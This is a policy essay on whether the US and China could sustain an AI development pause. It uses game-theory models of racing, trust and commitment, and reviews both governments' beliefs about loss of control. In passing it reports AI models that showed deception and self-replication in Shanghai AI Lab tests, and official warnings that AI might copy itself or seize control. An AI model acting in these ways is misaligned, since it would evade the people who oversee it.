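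A philosophy teacher reached the same condition in a LessWrong post, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*. In that model, a mutual pause is stable once a country that built superintelligence alone would expect a loss. If a ruler thinks a disaster is nine times as bad as victory is good, a 10% risk is enough. How much he dreads defeat doesn't matter, because nobody is defeated while nobody builds. (It does matter in Roussel's model, where someone still wins after a mutual pause.)

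Fear of defeat still affects how much a government has to trust its rival. Tan describes the follower as losing its sovereignty, but his formula gives it a payoff of 0 when the leader's AGI is safe, as if defeat only meant missing the prize. If the payoff for defeat is -20 instead, the confidence the follower needs in its rival when *D* is 20 rises from 21% to 77%. Mutual waiting remains an equilibrium, but few governments have that much confidence in an adversary.

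A growing prize could also end the wait. When *D* is 20, deploying alone becomes profitable once *V* passes 6.25, which turns the trust game into a prisoner's dilemma. A government that expects its rival to deploy at that point would do better to deploy just before. The rival, foreseeing this, would deploy slightly earlier still, and the same reasoning can lead both to deploy as early as the lower threshold of 1.25. So Tan's result holds for governments that are sure the wait will end with a race to take the prize. It fails if a lone deployer will still expect a loss, or if both governments believe they will share the prize, which makes his second remedy more useful than his first.

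### When stopping ends the danger

In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), the economists Drew Fudenberg of MIT and Andrew Koh of Columbia model rivals who can see each other's restraint and respond to it. In the first of their two models, two firms advance their technology until each stops for good. A disaster would end both firms' profits, but only further development risks one, so once both have stopped, they keep earning from what they have built without that risk.

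When the risk is high compared with the profit from advancing, the firms are in a trust game. Tan's governments would keep racing in that situation, because each assumes the other will accelerate. But Fudenberg and Koh prove that if each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither will go past the point where the extra danger would outweigh the gain from pulling ahead of a rival that had already stopped. Either firm can safely stop there, because the other will see it and have no reason to continue alone.

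The result requires both good information and trust. If firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, racing until disaster becomes another equilibrium. Fudenberg and Koh also let each firm suspect that its rival is a "crazy type" that will never stop. In the version where firms would otherwise stop immediately, a strong enough suspicion makes every equilibrium end in disaster, even if both firms are rational.

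### Pacing the frontier

The second model, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (September 2026), lets two firms change their speed at any moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (a race), and treats existing systems as a continuing danger. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and society's preparations, advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no risk while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, disaster can strike at a rate (the hazard) that rises or stays the same as the firm gets further ahead of the threshold. Pausing above the threshold therefore doesn't end the danger until the threshold catches up. Firms that pace themselves advance along the threshold at speed *g*.

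A firm's profits grow at a rate α as its own technology advances and shrink at a lower rate β as its rival's technology advances. The outcome depends on the effective hazard, which is the constant rate of danger that would make a race from the threshold worth the same as it is under the actual, changing danger. With α at 2, β at 1 and safety advancing at half the speed of a race (*g* = 0.5), there are three regions.

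| Effective hazard | What can last |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Only racing |
| 0.5 to 1 | Either racing or pacing |
| Above 1 | Only pacing |

The lower boundary, (1 − *g*)(α − β), is the extra profit growth the firms get when both race instead of pace. If the danger is smaller than that, they don't want a mutual slowdown. The upper boundary, (1 − *g*)α, is the extra profit growth a firm gets by racing instead of pacing when its rival races. If the danger is greater than that, a leading firm does better to slow down for a while, even though its rival won't.

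In one of the paper's examples, the effective hazard is 0.9 and a firm on the threshold has a small lead. If its rival will race whatever happens, the leader gets 0.345 by racing at once and 0.340 by pacing until the rival catches up. If the rival will start pacing when it catches up, the leader does better by pacing than by racing. The leader therefore loses very little by pacing even if the rival races, and whether pacing is worthwhile depends on how the leader expects the rival to respond.

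Hidden capabilities make pacing harder. AI companies use new models internally before they release them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a lag before a rival can see a firm's progress. In the middle region, the threat of a race can deter a firm from breaking away. But a firm that does break away builds a lead of (1 − *g*) times the lag before anyone responds, and it keeps that lead in the race that follows. If the lag is long enough, the threat of a race no longer deters firms from breaking away.

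The longest lag that pacing can survive depends heavily on the danger. With the same figures, a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard, the paper's formula gives a maximum lag of about 0.61 units of time when the hazard is 0.9, but about 0.09 when it is 0.6. Above the upper boundary, pacing can survive any lag. Rivals who fear a greater danger can therefore tolerate more secrecy, although a mutual race also remains an equilibrium at any lag. Outside evaluators who reported on internal models would shorten the lag.

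These firms lose only their future profits in a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh note that if firms cared at all about the harm to society, pacing would be easier to sustain and a permanent race would be possible in fewer cases. A firm that considered a disaster twice as bad as losing those profits would treat a hazard of 0.6 roughly like one of 1.2, which would move it from the middle region to the one where only pacing lasts. In Tan's result, by contrast, greater concern changes nothing or speeds up the race.

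They model profit-maximising firms, though, and say only that their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. In their model, a firm that falls behind earns less but survives and can catch up. A government that expected to lose its independence to the first country with AGI would have much more to fear from a rival's secret lead. Governments, unlike these firms, can also attack each other.

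### Whether holding back makes anyone safer

*D* cancels in Tan's model because the follower's restraint does not reduce the risk. The rival deploys anyway, and its AGI is as dangerous as the follower's would have been. If restraint does reduce the risk, a ruler who cares more about his people has more reason to choose it.

A government that is ahead can reduce the risk by itself, at least for a time. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the danger depends on the more advanced firm, so when that firm slows down, it creates a safe period that lasts until its rival catches up. A slowdown by the firm that is behind helps only if the leader slows down in response, and it may make the leader less willing to wait for its rival.

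An exception arises if each advanced system is a separate danger, because pausing could then be the better choice even against a rival that builds. Tan assumes that the first AGI settles everything, but the LessWrong poster, replying to a comment, considered the case where the loser's unsafe AI could also cause a disaster. Suppose each country's system has an independent 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. Two systems carry a 36% risk, so a country that stopped alone would cut the danger to its own people by 16 percentage points. That gives a ruler who cares about them a strong reason to stop, even one who is behind and expects to lose.

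Suppose the United States is ahead and Chinese officials believe it will deploy superintelligence whatever China does. If they also believe the first system will determine the outcome for everyone, their concern for Chinese lives gives them no reason to slow down. It may even give them a reason to speed up, if they think American engineers are careless.

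## Do the two governments believe AI endangers their people?

A ruler's concern for his people can restrain him only if he thinks AI might harm them. The loss he expects from a catastrophe is the harm it would do multiplied by the probability he assigns to it, so if he thinks the probability is zero, he expects no loss, however much he cares about his people.

Suppose two rulers care equally about their citizens, and each considers a catastrophe 20 times as bad as coming second in the race. Accelerating alone is worth 0.3 to each of them, as in one example from the RAND model by Abraham and colleagues. The first ruler thinks a race carries a 10% chance of catastrophe. His expected loss is 2, so he will hold back if he is more than 15% sure that his rival will. The second ruler puts the chance at 1%. He races whatever his rival does, because his expected loss is only 0.2, less than he gains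 by accelerating. He would behave like the first ruler only if he considered a catastrophe 200 times as bad as coming second.

A ruler's estimate of the chance of catastrophe also combines at least two beliefs, about whether anyone will soon build AI that could escape human control and whether it would then escape. If he sees a 2% chance that anyone will build superintelligence while he is in office and a 50% chance that it would then escape, his estimate is again 1%. He could therefore accept most of what worried researchers tell him and still race.

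### Loss of control in Chinese official texts

Chinese officials have written about the danger for some years. The government-backed AI Safety Governance Framework warned in 2024 that AI might one day acquire resources, copy itself and try to seize control from humans. The second version, released in September 2025, made preventing loss of control one of its principles. But the framework is non-binding guidance.

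More senior people have spoken in vaguer terms. Ding Xuexiang, one of the Communist Party's seven top leaders, warned against unrestrained AI competition at Davos in January 2025, according to *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) by Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. That April, Xi told the Politburo that AI brought risks China had never faced, and he asked for systems to monitor the technology, give early warning and respond to emergencies. Zheng Nanning, the scientist who briefed the Politburo on AI that month, warned in July that AI which repeatedly improves itself could escape control, as Concordia AI's *Special Edition* reported. So at least one person with access to China's leaders takes the danger seriously, though outsiders don't know whether he raised it with them.

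Xi went further in July 2026, when he attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai in person for the first time. He said countries must "ensure that AI is always under human control" and keep refining measures "to forestall loss of control" (*Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, China Daily, 2026). Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies wrote in DigiChina's *Forum* that this was his first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI. He had raised it in January, but about future technologies in general.

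Arcesati was not sure that Xi meant what Western safety researchers mean. In Chinese policy, "controllable" technology can mean technology that the party controls politically, that hackers cannot break into, or that does not depend on foreign suppliers. She saw one hint of a deeper worry in Xi's distinction between "inherent" and "secondary" risks. An inherent risk would presumably come from the way a model is built, whatever its users do with it.

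Xi did not mention superintelligence or say that anyone might die. He praised AI as "a new engine of world economic growth" before discussing its dangers, and he asked for the same monitoring, warning and emergency systems as he had fifteen months earlier. In November he told Trump that their countries should keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). At the same summit he told other Asia-Pacific leaders that AI and the digital economy were "the engines of innovation-driven growth", according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026).

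### What Chinese researchers test and publish

In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published tests of 18 models for dangerous abilities, including deception, self-replication and collusion between AI agents. The researchers set red lines for intolerable risk and lower yellow lines as early warnings. No model crossed a red line, but most crossed the yellow line for persuasion, and some reasoning models crossed those for self-replication or deception. These tests are better evidence of what the laboratory's researchers worry about than of what Xi worries about, and an official who read the results could reasonably have felt reassured.

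In February 2026, a think tank under China's industry ministry added self-awareness, deception and loss of control to its safety benchmark for AI models, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. Ministries usually have some say over what their think tanks work on, so this is slightly stronger evidence of official interest.

The number of Chinese papers on frontier safety, meaning the safety of the most advanced models, has also grown. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 a month over the previous six months. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, by the Bloomberg columnist Thorbecke (2026), cites a later count in which monthly output rose by about 60% between June 2025 and April 2026. Chinese AI research as a whole probably grew too, so safety's share of it may have risen much less. Still, the papers weaken the common claim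 that nobody in China thinks about the problem. Xi could get a second opinion on Amodei's warnings from Chinese scientists whom he has no reason to suspect of working for an American company.

### Growth comes first

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke argued in The Wire China in 2025 that China was not racing towards AGI. Most of its influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was near, and its top leaders had not made it a national goal. The leaders wanted to spread AI through the economy, partly to make China less dependent on cheap exports. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke saw no sign of a state programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

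They took this as good news for cooperation, and it may be. But an adviser who doubts that AGI is near has little reason to fear losing control of it soon. If they are right, China's rulers are less tempted to race for superintelligence than Americans suppose, but also less frightened of it. Such a government might readily sign an agreement to restrain something it doesn't expect to build, then lose interest in the agreement once it expects to build it.

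Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reported that a major Chinese state-affiliated think tank accepted that people might lose control of AGI, but gave the problem a medium-to-low priority because it thought this unlikely in the near term. Xiao Qian, vice-dean of an AI governance institute at Tsinghua University, listed loss of control among the risks of frontier AI in Tsinghua CISS's *Beyond the AI race* (2026). She then wrote that China has consistently drawn attention to other matters, such as digital inequality and poorer countries' access to AI.

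Officials in Beijing may no longer think AGI is distant. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke wrote before July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model powerful enough to alarm policymakers in Washington. Officials who see their own companies nearing the frontier have more reason to consider what more advanced AI could do.

### Whether the worry is only convenient

American sceptics explain Xi's words differently. They argue that the side that is behind loses little by voicing worry, and gains if the side that is ahead becomes alarmed and slows down. Trump suggested something like this on 26 September 2026, when he told reporters, "They want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the American lead at a year or more.

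According to Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, Chinese officials treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant concern while Chinese models lagged, and regulated only what people did with them. They began to say more about it as the models caught up. If Chinese leaders had been pretending to worry, one would expect them to have sounded most worried when they were furthest behind.

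Beijing's suspicion of American calls to slow down also counts against the sceptics. Thorbecke recounts that a social media account affiliated with Chinese state television repeated this suspicion before the autumn talks. If Beijing only wanted to frighten the Americans into stopping, it would presumably have been pleased that they were already frightened. Its suspicion makes more sense if it expected any limits to bind China too and didn't think the danger great enough to justify them.

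Lu's own explanation was that a country near the frontier wants foreign governments and customers to think it is responsible, though she left open whether the change was "strategic or opportunistic". Her explanation fits the timing as well as sincere fear does. The sceptics are probably wrong that Beijing's worry is a trick to slow America down, but it may still not be sincere fear.

### Trump and the warnings

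Trump has publicly rated the danger much lower than Xi has. On 14 September 2026, he spoke by phone to Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, in front of a conference audience in Los Angeles. He called warnings about AI a hoax and said, "The robots are not going to be taking over the world", according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. That day he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president, in a post quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump dismisses need for guardrails as a 'SICK conspiracy' against AI* (2026). At the end of his summit with Xi later that month, he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

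He was answering people who build the technology. Two days before the call, Amodei had warned that within six to twelve months AI might be able to coordinate swarms of agents powerful enough to take over the internet. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed Amodei's call for a slowdown. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reported that Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade at more than 10%. Hubinger's figure is close to the first ruler's estimate in the example. Trump's remark about robots, taken literally, implies a probability well below the second ruler's.

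Trump and his allies discount the warnings because of who gives them. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. One possible answer is that they are frightened. David Sacks's answer was "regulatory capture", meaning that the leading companies want rules that would hold back newer rivals. That could explain Amodei's essay or Altman's support for it, but it is a poor explanation for the Anthropic researcher who resigned that month because he feared AI might wipe out humanity. Huang, who has dismissed the risks as overblown, also had a financial interest, since a slowdown would have cut demand for his chips.

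The government leading the race benefits from denying the danger, just as the one behind benefits from expressing worry. Trump had reasons to play down any concern, since share prices slipped on the morning of his call at the prospect of a slower build-out and he was facing midterm elections. He may therefore be more worried than he sounds. Some of his officials were pressing for stronger safety measures, according to The Straits Times' *Trump brushes off AI doomsaying to guard US lead over China*, while others warned that regulation would stifle innovation.

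The same article describes a June 2024 meeting where two OpenAI executives showed Trump a program that makes videos. He asked what would happen if foreign adversaries used AI to impersonate him. Chan attributed much the same fear to policymakers in Beijing. Rulers in both countries seem to find it easier to imagine their enemies using AI than to imagine AI escaping human control.

By 19 November Trump had softened his language. He told the Asia-Pacific leaders that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed very careful management (Korea JoongAng Daily, *Trump hails ‘super intelligence’ while calls for caution at APEC summit*). In the same speech he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" (News, *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China*, 2026). IANS noted that the excerpts circulated by the White House press pool included no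 new executive action or legislative proposal.

Some members of Congress are far more worried than the president. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, proposed a ban on developing superintelligence in September 2026. A year earlier the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal had introduced a bill that would make developers submit advanced systems to a federal testing programme, partly to measure the risk of losing control of them. But Congress as a whole was divided and had done little, and the House was in recess until November. Congress would need a two-thirds majority in both chambers to impose limits that Trump opposed.

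### What the public thinks

Poll results on whether AI will destroy humanity vary widely with the question asked. The results in the table come from Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things*, The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) and The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

| Poll of US adults | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov for Yahoo, October 2025 | How likely it is that "AI will destroy humanity" | 53% somewhat or very likely |
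| Public First for Politico, September 2026 | How great a risk AI poses of destroying humanity | 17% almost certain to, 20% significant risk, 26% moderate risk |
| Ipsos for ABC News and The Washington Post, October 2026 | How great a risk of human extinction the growth of AI brings | 33% high risk |

The 53% figure deserves the least weight, because many people seem to agree with whatever prediction the pollster reads out. In the same survey, 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, and 63% thought it likely that AI would become too intellectually advanced for humans to control. At least 24% must have called both likely, although the predictions are hard to reconcile. The two later polls are closer to each other and suggest that about a third of Americans see a serious danger of extinction.

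A larger number want AI to slow down. In a September 2026 Ipsos poll for Reuters, 55% of Americans said a slowdown would be good and 13% said it would be bad. In the same poll, 73% said developing AI safely and responsibly was more important than staying ahead of the rest of the world, while 23% said the opposite. That question comes closest to the choice between restraint and racing, but it's easy for people to choose safety when the pollster doesn't say what they would have to give up. Public First found less support for a pause, with 48% in favour and 31% wanting development to continue. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it.

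Americans held these opinions before the September warnings. In February, 63% said AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% thought it was developing too fast when polled in late September, after a summer of hacks by AI agents and two weeks of alarm from the industry. Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* reports that about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while fewer than half said that about competing with China.

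The best-known surveys that include China cover AI's benefits rather than the risk of extinction. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of Chinese respondents agreed that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. Ipsos surveys China online, so its sample is more urban and better educated than the population, and some respondents there may hesitate to criticise a technology that the government promotes. But the 44-point gap is too large for these problems to explain entirely.

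Public opinion has not yet forced either government to hold back. Only about three in ten Americans approve of how Trump handles AI, and some Republican candidates distanced themselves from his policy before the midterms, especially from his support for data centres, according to iDNES.cz's *Dvě třetiny Američanů odmítají nová datová centra*. His party then lost ground, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Yet he spoke against "globalist regulation" sixteen days after the election. Among Republicans who identify with his movement, 80% approve of his record on AI, and the constitution bars him from running again. About half of Americans trust neither party on the issue, so a candidate could probably win votes in 2028 by proposing to slow AI down.

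Xi faces no election and, if the Ipsos survey is even roughly right, little public demand for restraint on AI. The end of zero-COVID suggests that public anger can change Beijing's policy quickly. But those protesters wanted fewer precautions, and anger over AI might well be about jobs rather than survival.

### Acts that would reveal belief

Xi's speech and Trump's phone call don't establish what either leader believes, because Xi could have given his speech without seeing any danger in AI, and Trump could have made his call while seeing a great deal. A government's actions are better evidence of its beliefs, provided that it would not have taken them for some other reason.

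A government's limits on its own developers are evidence only that it believes in the danger those limits address. China has banned AI partners for minors, which suggests that officials worry about children. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes planned Chinese standards for AI agents, which deal mainly with data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread between systems, though they include some constraints on autonomy and ways for people to intervene. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports an agreement that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI. That agreement deals with what commanders may delegate to a machine, not with a machine that escapes human control. A law that made developers stop training any model that failed a test for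 loss of control would be much better evidence that a government believes in that danger. Neither government was known to have such a law in November 2026.

Spending on safety research is harder to interpret, because a government that wanted to win the race would also pay for research on controlling AI. An army or a factory has little use for an AI that ignores its instructions. The amount spent may still indicate how seriously a government takes the danger. Congress gave the US AI Safety Institute up to $10 million in 2024, in a country where technology companies invest hundreds of billions of dollars. A government that saw a 10% chance of catastrophe would not think that enough. The Trump administration later removed the word "safety" from the institute's name.

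A government would show most convincingly that it believes AI is dangerous by halting one of its own projects, because it would be giving up something valuable. The nearest American example is the Trump administration's temporary ban on one of Anthropic's more advanced models. Trump said he had stopped the company from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. But his administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic, and a government that feared advanced AI in general would have had reason to restrain Anthropic's competitors too. If either government has cancelled a secret military project because it might escape control, that would be excellent evidence for the same reason that Andropov's secret speech to the KGB was. Outsiders would probably learn of the cancellation only decades later, as they did of the speech.

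Neither government has paused AI development, but their leaders may still see a danger. A leader who fears a catastrophe will still race if he is sure that his rival will, as in the RAND model. Some precautions, though, would hardly slow a country down, such as inspecting its own laboratories, rehearsing its response to an AI escape, and making developers report safety test results. A leader who feared a catastrophe would want these even if he had no trust in his rival. Neglecting them is therefore stronger evidence that he doesn't believe in the danger than refusing to pause is.

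Both governments have to some extent neglected the dangers of AI. China's guidelines for AI emergencies mention frontier risks only briefly, and the AI clause in its revised Cybersecurity Law adds no legal requirements, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. Only five of ten leading Chinese developers reported safety evaluations alongside any release in the year before Concordia's 2026 report. In the United States, The Straits Times described Trump's June order on AI cybersecurity as "largely toothless", and he has largely left the companies to police themselves. Xi's government has at least begun to build some safeguards, so its leaders probably consider loss of control more likely than Trump does. It's hard to believe that either government puts the chance near 10%.

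## Why a sincere promise may still be broken

Suppose both governments came to believe there was a 10% chance of catastrophe, and each promised to pause AI development because it wanted to protect its people. Either might still break its promise a few years later if one of them had become much stronger, changed leaders or lost control of its own laboratories.

### Rivals who understand each other perfectly

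The standard account of this problem is about war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why governments fight, since war is costly and some settlement would leave both sides better off. One answer was that each side hides its true strength and resolve to bargain better. The other was the commitment problem, in which both sides prefer a settlement to war but at least one would later have a reason to break it.

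Earlier theories mostly traced distrust between states to uncertainty about motives, but Fearon's commitment problems arise even when each government knows exactly what the other wants and neither's aims ever change. Proof that Xi and an American president both loved their people would therefore not be enough to solve such a problem.

Fearon's simplest example is a pair of gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than fight a duel. They are in a prisoner's dilemma, because both would gain from a deal to leave each other alone, but without a sheriff neither has good reason to believe the other will keep it. Fearon was much less worried about trust games, because he thought two states that only needed to coordinate could do so by talking. That seems too optimistic for an AI race, where a promise to pause is such weak evidence that a state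 will do so.

Another of Fearon's examples involves a country that is growing stronger. In 1914 German leaders feared that Russia's growing power would let it push harder against Austria-Hungary in the Balkans. Russia might have liked to avert a German attack by promising not to push harder there. But once Russia was stronger, it would have had every reason to break that promise, and Fearon thought it too obviously unenforceable to be worth proposing. He claimed only that this fear made Berlin more willing to risk a world war, not that it caused the war by itself.

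A declining state in this position fears the terms it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it doesn't expect an invasion. Chinese officials could likewise believe that Americans wish them no harm and still fear what an American government with superintelligence would ask for.

### When power shifts too fast

Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that a single condition covers all of Fearon's cases. In his model, two states divide something worth 1 each year. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is how much they value next year compared with this year, so the whole future is worth *B* = 1/(1 − δ). *M*₁ and *M*₂ are what each state could expect to get by fighting, and they add up to less than *B* because war destroys part of the prize.

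Suppose State 1 will be stronger next year. To keep State 2 from attacking now, it has to offer at least *M*₂(*t*), what State 2 could get by fighting today. It can give up everything this year, which is worth 1. But nobody would believe a promise to accept less in later years than it will by then be able to take, *M*₁(*t*+1). Its best credible offer is therefore 1 + δ[*B* − *M*₁(*t*+1)]. If State 2 can get more than that by fighting, no bargain is possible. Rearranged, the condition for failure is:

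δ*M*₁(*t*+1) − *M*₁(*t*) > *B* − [*M*₁(*t*) + *M*₂(*t*)]

The left side measures how fast State 1's power grows, and the right side is what the two states save by not fighting.

For example, if δ is 0.9, the whole future is worth 10. Each state starts with an even chance of winning a war, and State 1 is about to build an AI that will improve its chance.

| War destroys | State 1's chance after the breakthrough | Growth in its power | Saved by not fighting | Is a bargain possible? |
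|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 70% | 1.04 | 2 | Yes |
| 20% | 90% | 2.48 | 2 | No |
| 40% | 90% | 1.86 | 4 | Yes |

Concern for citizens helps here, because rulers who care about their people will think a war destroys more of what they value. If both rulers put the loss from war above 29%, some bargain is possible even if the breakthrough would make State 1 certain to win.

A possible bargain may still fail. In the first and third rows, the bargain works only if State 1 settles for what it could have got by fighting. If it instead took everything State 2 would give up to avoid a fight, State 2 would do better to attack now. State 1's leaders might sincerely promise to take less, but they would be promising before they knew how it felt to be so strong.

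The LessWrong essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to the period before one state builds superintelligence, and concludes that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war. Similarly, a government that expected its rival to break a pause could break it first.

### Promises that retaliation protects

In the repeated version of the RAND model, the threat of a future race could sustain a pause. A more general condition applies to any prisoner's dilemma. Let *T* be the yearly payoff from racing alone, *R* the payoff from mutual restraint and *P* the payoff from a mutual race. Suppose that after any breach both sides race forever. A government that keeps its promise gets *R* every year, worth *R*/(1 − δ) in all. One that breaks it gets *T* once and *P* from then on, worth *T* + δ*P*/(1 − δ). Keeping the promise is at least as good if:

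δ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*)

If *T* is 4, *R* is 3 and *P* is 1, the threshold is one third, so the promise holds if rulers value next year at least a third as much as this year. If a mutual race is less terrible, so that *P* is 2, the threshold rises to one half. Rulers who dread a race, perhaps because they fear for their people, can therefore keep a promise that less frightened rulers would break.

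But the formula assumes that the victim of a breach can still retaliate. If cheating produces a breakthrough that settles the contest, the cheater gets 4 every year instead of 3, and no value of δ below 1 would deter it. Fearon made the same point about the gunslingers. However long they expect to live as neighbours, one who is killed can't punish the other.

Many cases would fall in between. If *h* is the chance that a breach wins outright before the rival can respond, the right side of the condition must be divided by 1 − *h*.

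| Chance that cheating wins outright | Lowest δ at which the promise holds (*T* = 4, *R* = 3, *P* = 1) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.33 |
| 25% | 0.44 |
| 50% | 0.67 |
| 75% | None |

A ruler who feared a mutual race more could keep his promise at a larger *h*. With *P* at −5, he would keep it even with *h* at 75%, if δ were at least 0.44. With *h* at 100%, that fear would make no difference, because he wouldn't expect a mutual race to follow.

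Fear of a catastrophe can also protect a promise by making racing alone unattractive. In that case *T* is below *R*, the governments are in a trust game, and neither has to be threatened into keeping its promise. But this protection may not last. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a ruler with a catastrophe cost of 4 keeps to a mutual pause if a race carries a 15% risk, but leaves if his engineers convince him that they have cut the risk to 5% without losing speed. Progress in safety research, one of the main purposes of a pause, could therefore end the pause early. The ruler would break his promise without caring any less about his people, and his engineers might be wrong.

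### Whether a lead would be decisive

Fearon himself doubts that one breakthrough would settle the contest between nuclear powers. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argued that AGI is unlikely to let its owner conquer a country with nuclear weapons. A nuclear power can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. To escape that threat, the owner of an AGI would need either a first strike that disarmed the enemy or a nearly perfect defence.

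The attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers and hidden stockpiles at about the same time, in an operation that nobody could test. Its defences would have to stop bombs smuggled in by truck as well as those carried on missiles. The threatened country could also respond by using decoys, disconnecting its control systems from outside networks, or even putting missile submarines in a large lake. Fearon's example of how far nuclear weapons protect weak countries is North Korea, which no sensible American president would invade even though its economy is tiny compared with America's.

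His argument in this chapter implies that the shift in power would be smaller than people fear, though he doesn't return to his 1995 model. If he is right, a country whose rival broke a pause could still defend its vital interests, so it could still retaliate, and promises would be easier to keep.

Fearon's argument is mostly about conquest. A government might break a pause to gain wealth or influence over other countries without wanting to occupy them. He also says he has no considered view on AI systems that threaten security by themselves. Governments also act on expectations that may be mistaken. In the same volume, Karl Mueller of RAND points out that stability depends less on what AGI can do than on what leaders believe it can do. Trump's claim that whoever wins AI wins suggests he expects the winner to gain a decisive advantage. If Chinese officials think he believes this, they have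 a reason to doubt his promises even if Fearon is right.

### New leaders

The models treat a country as a single player who stays in the game, but a president's successors can abandon his promises. Barack Obama's government agreed in 2015 to lift sanctions on Iran in return for limits on its nuclear programme. Obama presumably meant to keep that promise, but Donald Trump left the agreement in 2018, even though international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. A Chinese official considering an AI pause with Trump would face the same problem, because Trump couldn't say what the next president would do after January 2029.

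Senate ratification would offer only limited assurance, because a later president could still withdraw. The Senate approved the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences by 88 votes to 2, but George W. Bush withdrew from it thirty years later without asking Congress.

Xi's promises should last longer than an American president's because he may stay in office much longer, but few people in China could stop him from changing his mind. In September 2015 he said at the White House that China did not intend to militarise the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea. By 2018, according to American officials, China had put missiles on three of its outposts there. Beijing blamed American naval patrols for provoking it. Washington would have trouble telling whether Xi was lying in 2015 or meant what he said and later found the islands too useful to leave unarmed.

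### Agencies and companies that disobey

A ruler may also want to keep a promise that his subordinates break. Some proposals for an AI treaty rely on politically independent national regulators, which China does not have. Chinese authorities can be strict when the leadership supports them, as they were in 2020 when they halted the stock market listing of the financial company Ant Group days after its founder had publicly criticised financial regulation. But a regulator would be in a much weaker position if it found a violation at an AI company the leadership wanted to protect.

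Local officials are another obstacle. When Beijing began a campaign against smog in 2013, officials in Hebei and Shandong protected local industry by under-reporting emissions and disabling monitors until the central government sent its own inspectors. Officials who depend on economic growth for promotion might also protect a local AI company by delaying an inspection or adjusting a safety test. Companies can also act alone. The Chinese shopping company Pinduoduo put code into its app that exploited flaws in Android phones to collect users' data. An AI company might train several models just below a treaty's limit and then combine them.

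These cases suggest that a pause would be most likely to hold in China if its leaders considered it a high priority, and the previous section gave reasons to doubt that they would. The cases don't show that Beijing is unable to enforce a treaty. It enforced its smog campaign after taking over the inspections, and its civil nuclear industry has long worked with inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency.

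The American government has similar problems. Private companies build the country's leading models, and they could challenge a pause in court or lobby Congress to weaken it. Federal agencies don't always obey orders either. In 1970, Richard Nixon ordered the destruction of the country's toxin weapons. Five years later, a Senate committee learned that people at the CIA had kept about 11 grams of shellfish poison, enough to kill thousands.

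### The Soviet Union and the Biological Weapons Convention

The Soviet Union broke the rules on biological weapons on a far larger scale, and did so under its leaders' direction. Few governments had better reason to fear disease. Raymond Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, cites a Soviet epidemiologist's estimate that 20 to 30 million people in Soviet territory caught typhus between 1918 and 1922, and that about a tenth of them died. Lenin warned that either socialism would defeat the lice that spread it or the lice would defeat socialism.

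The Soviet government nevertheless started a biological weapons programme in 1928. In 1937 a scientist at one of its institutes unknowingly caught plague from an experiment and travelled to Moscow. He and two people he infected died before health officials contained the outbreak. The Kremlin decided that the institute had endangered the capital, moved it to an island about 350 kilometres away and let it continue. The leaders evidently didn't want plague in Moscow, but they thought they could keep the weapons and manage the danger.

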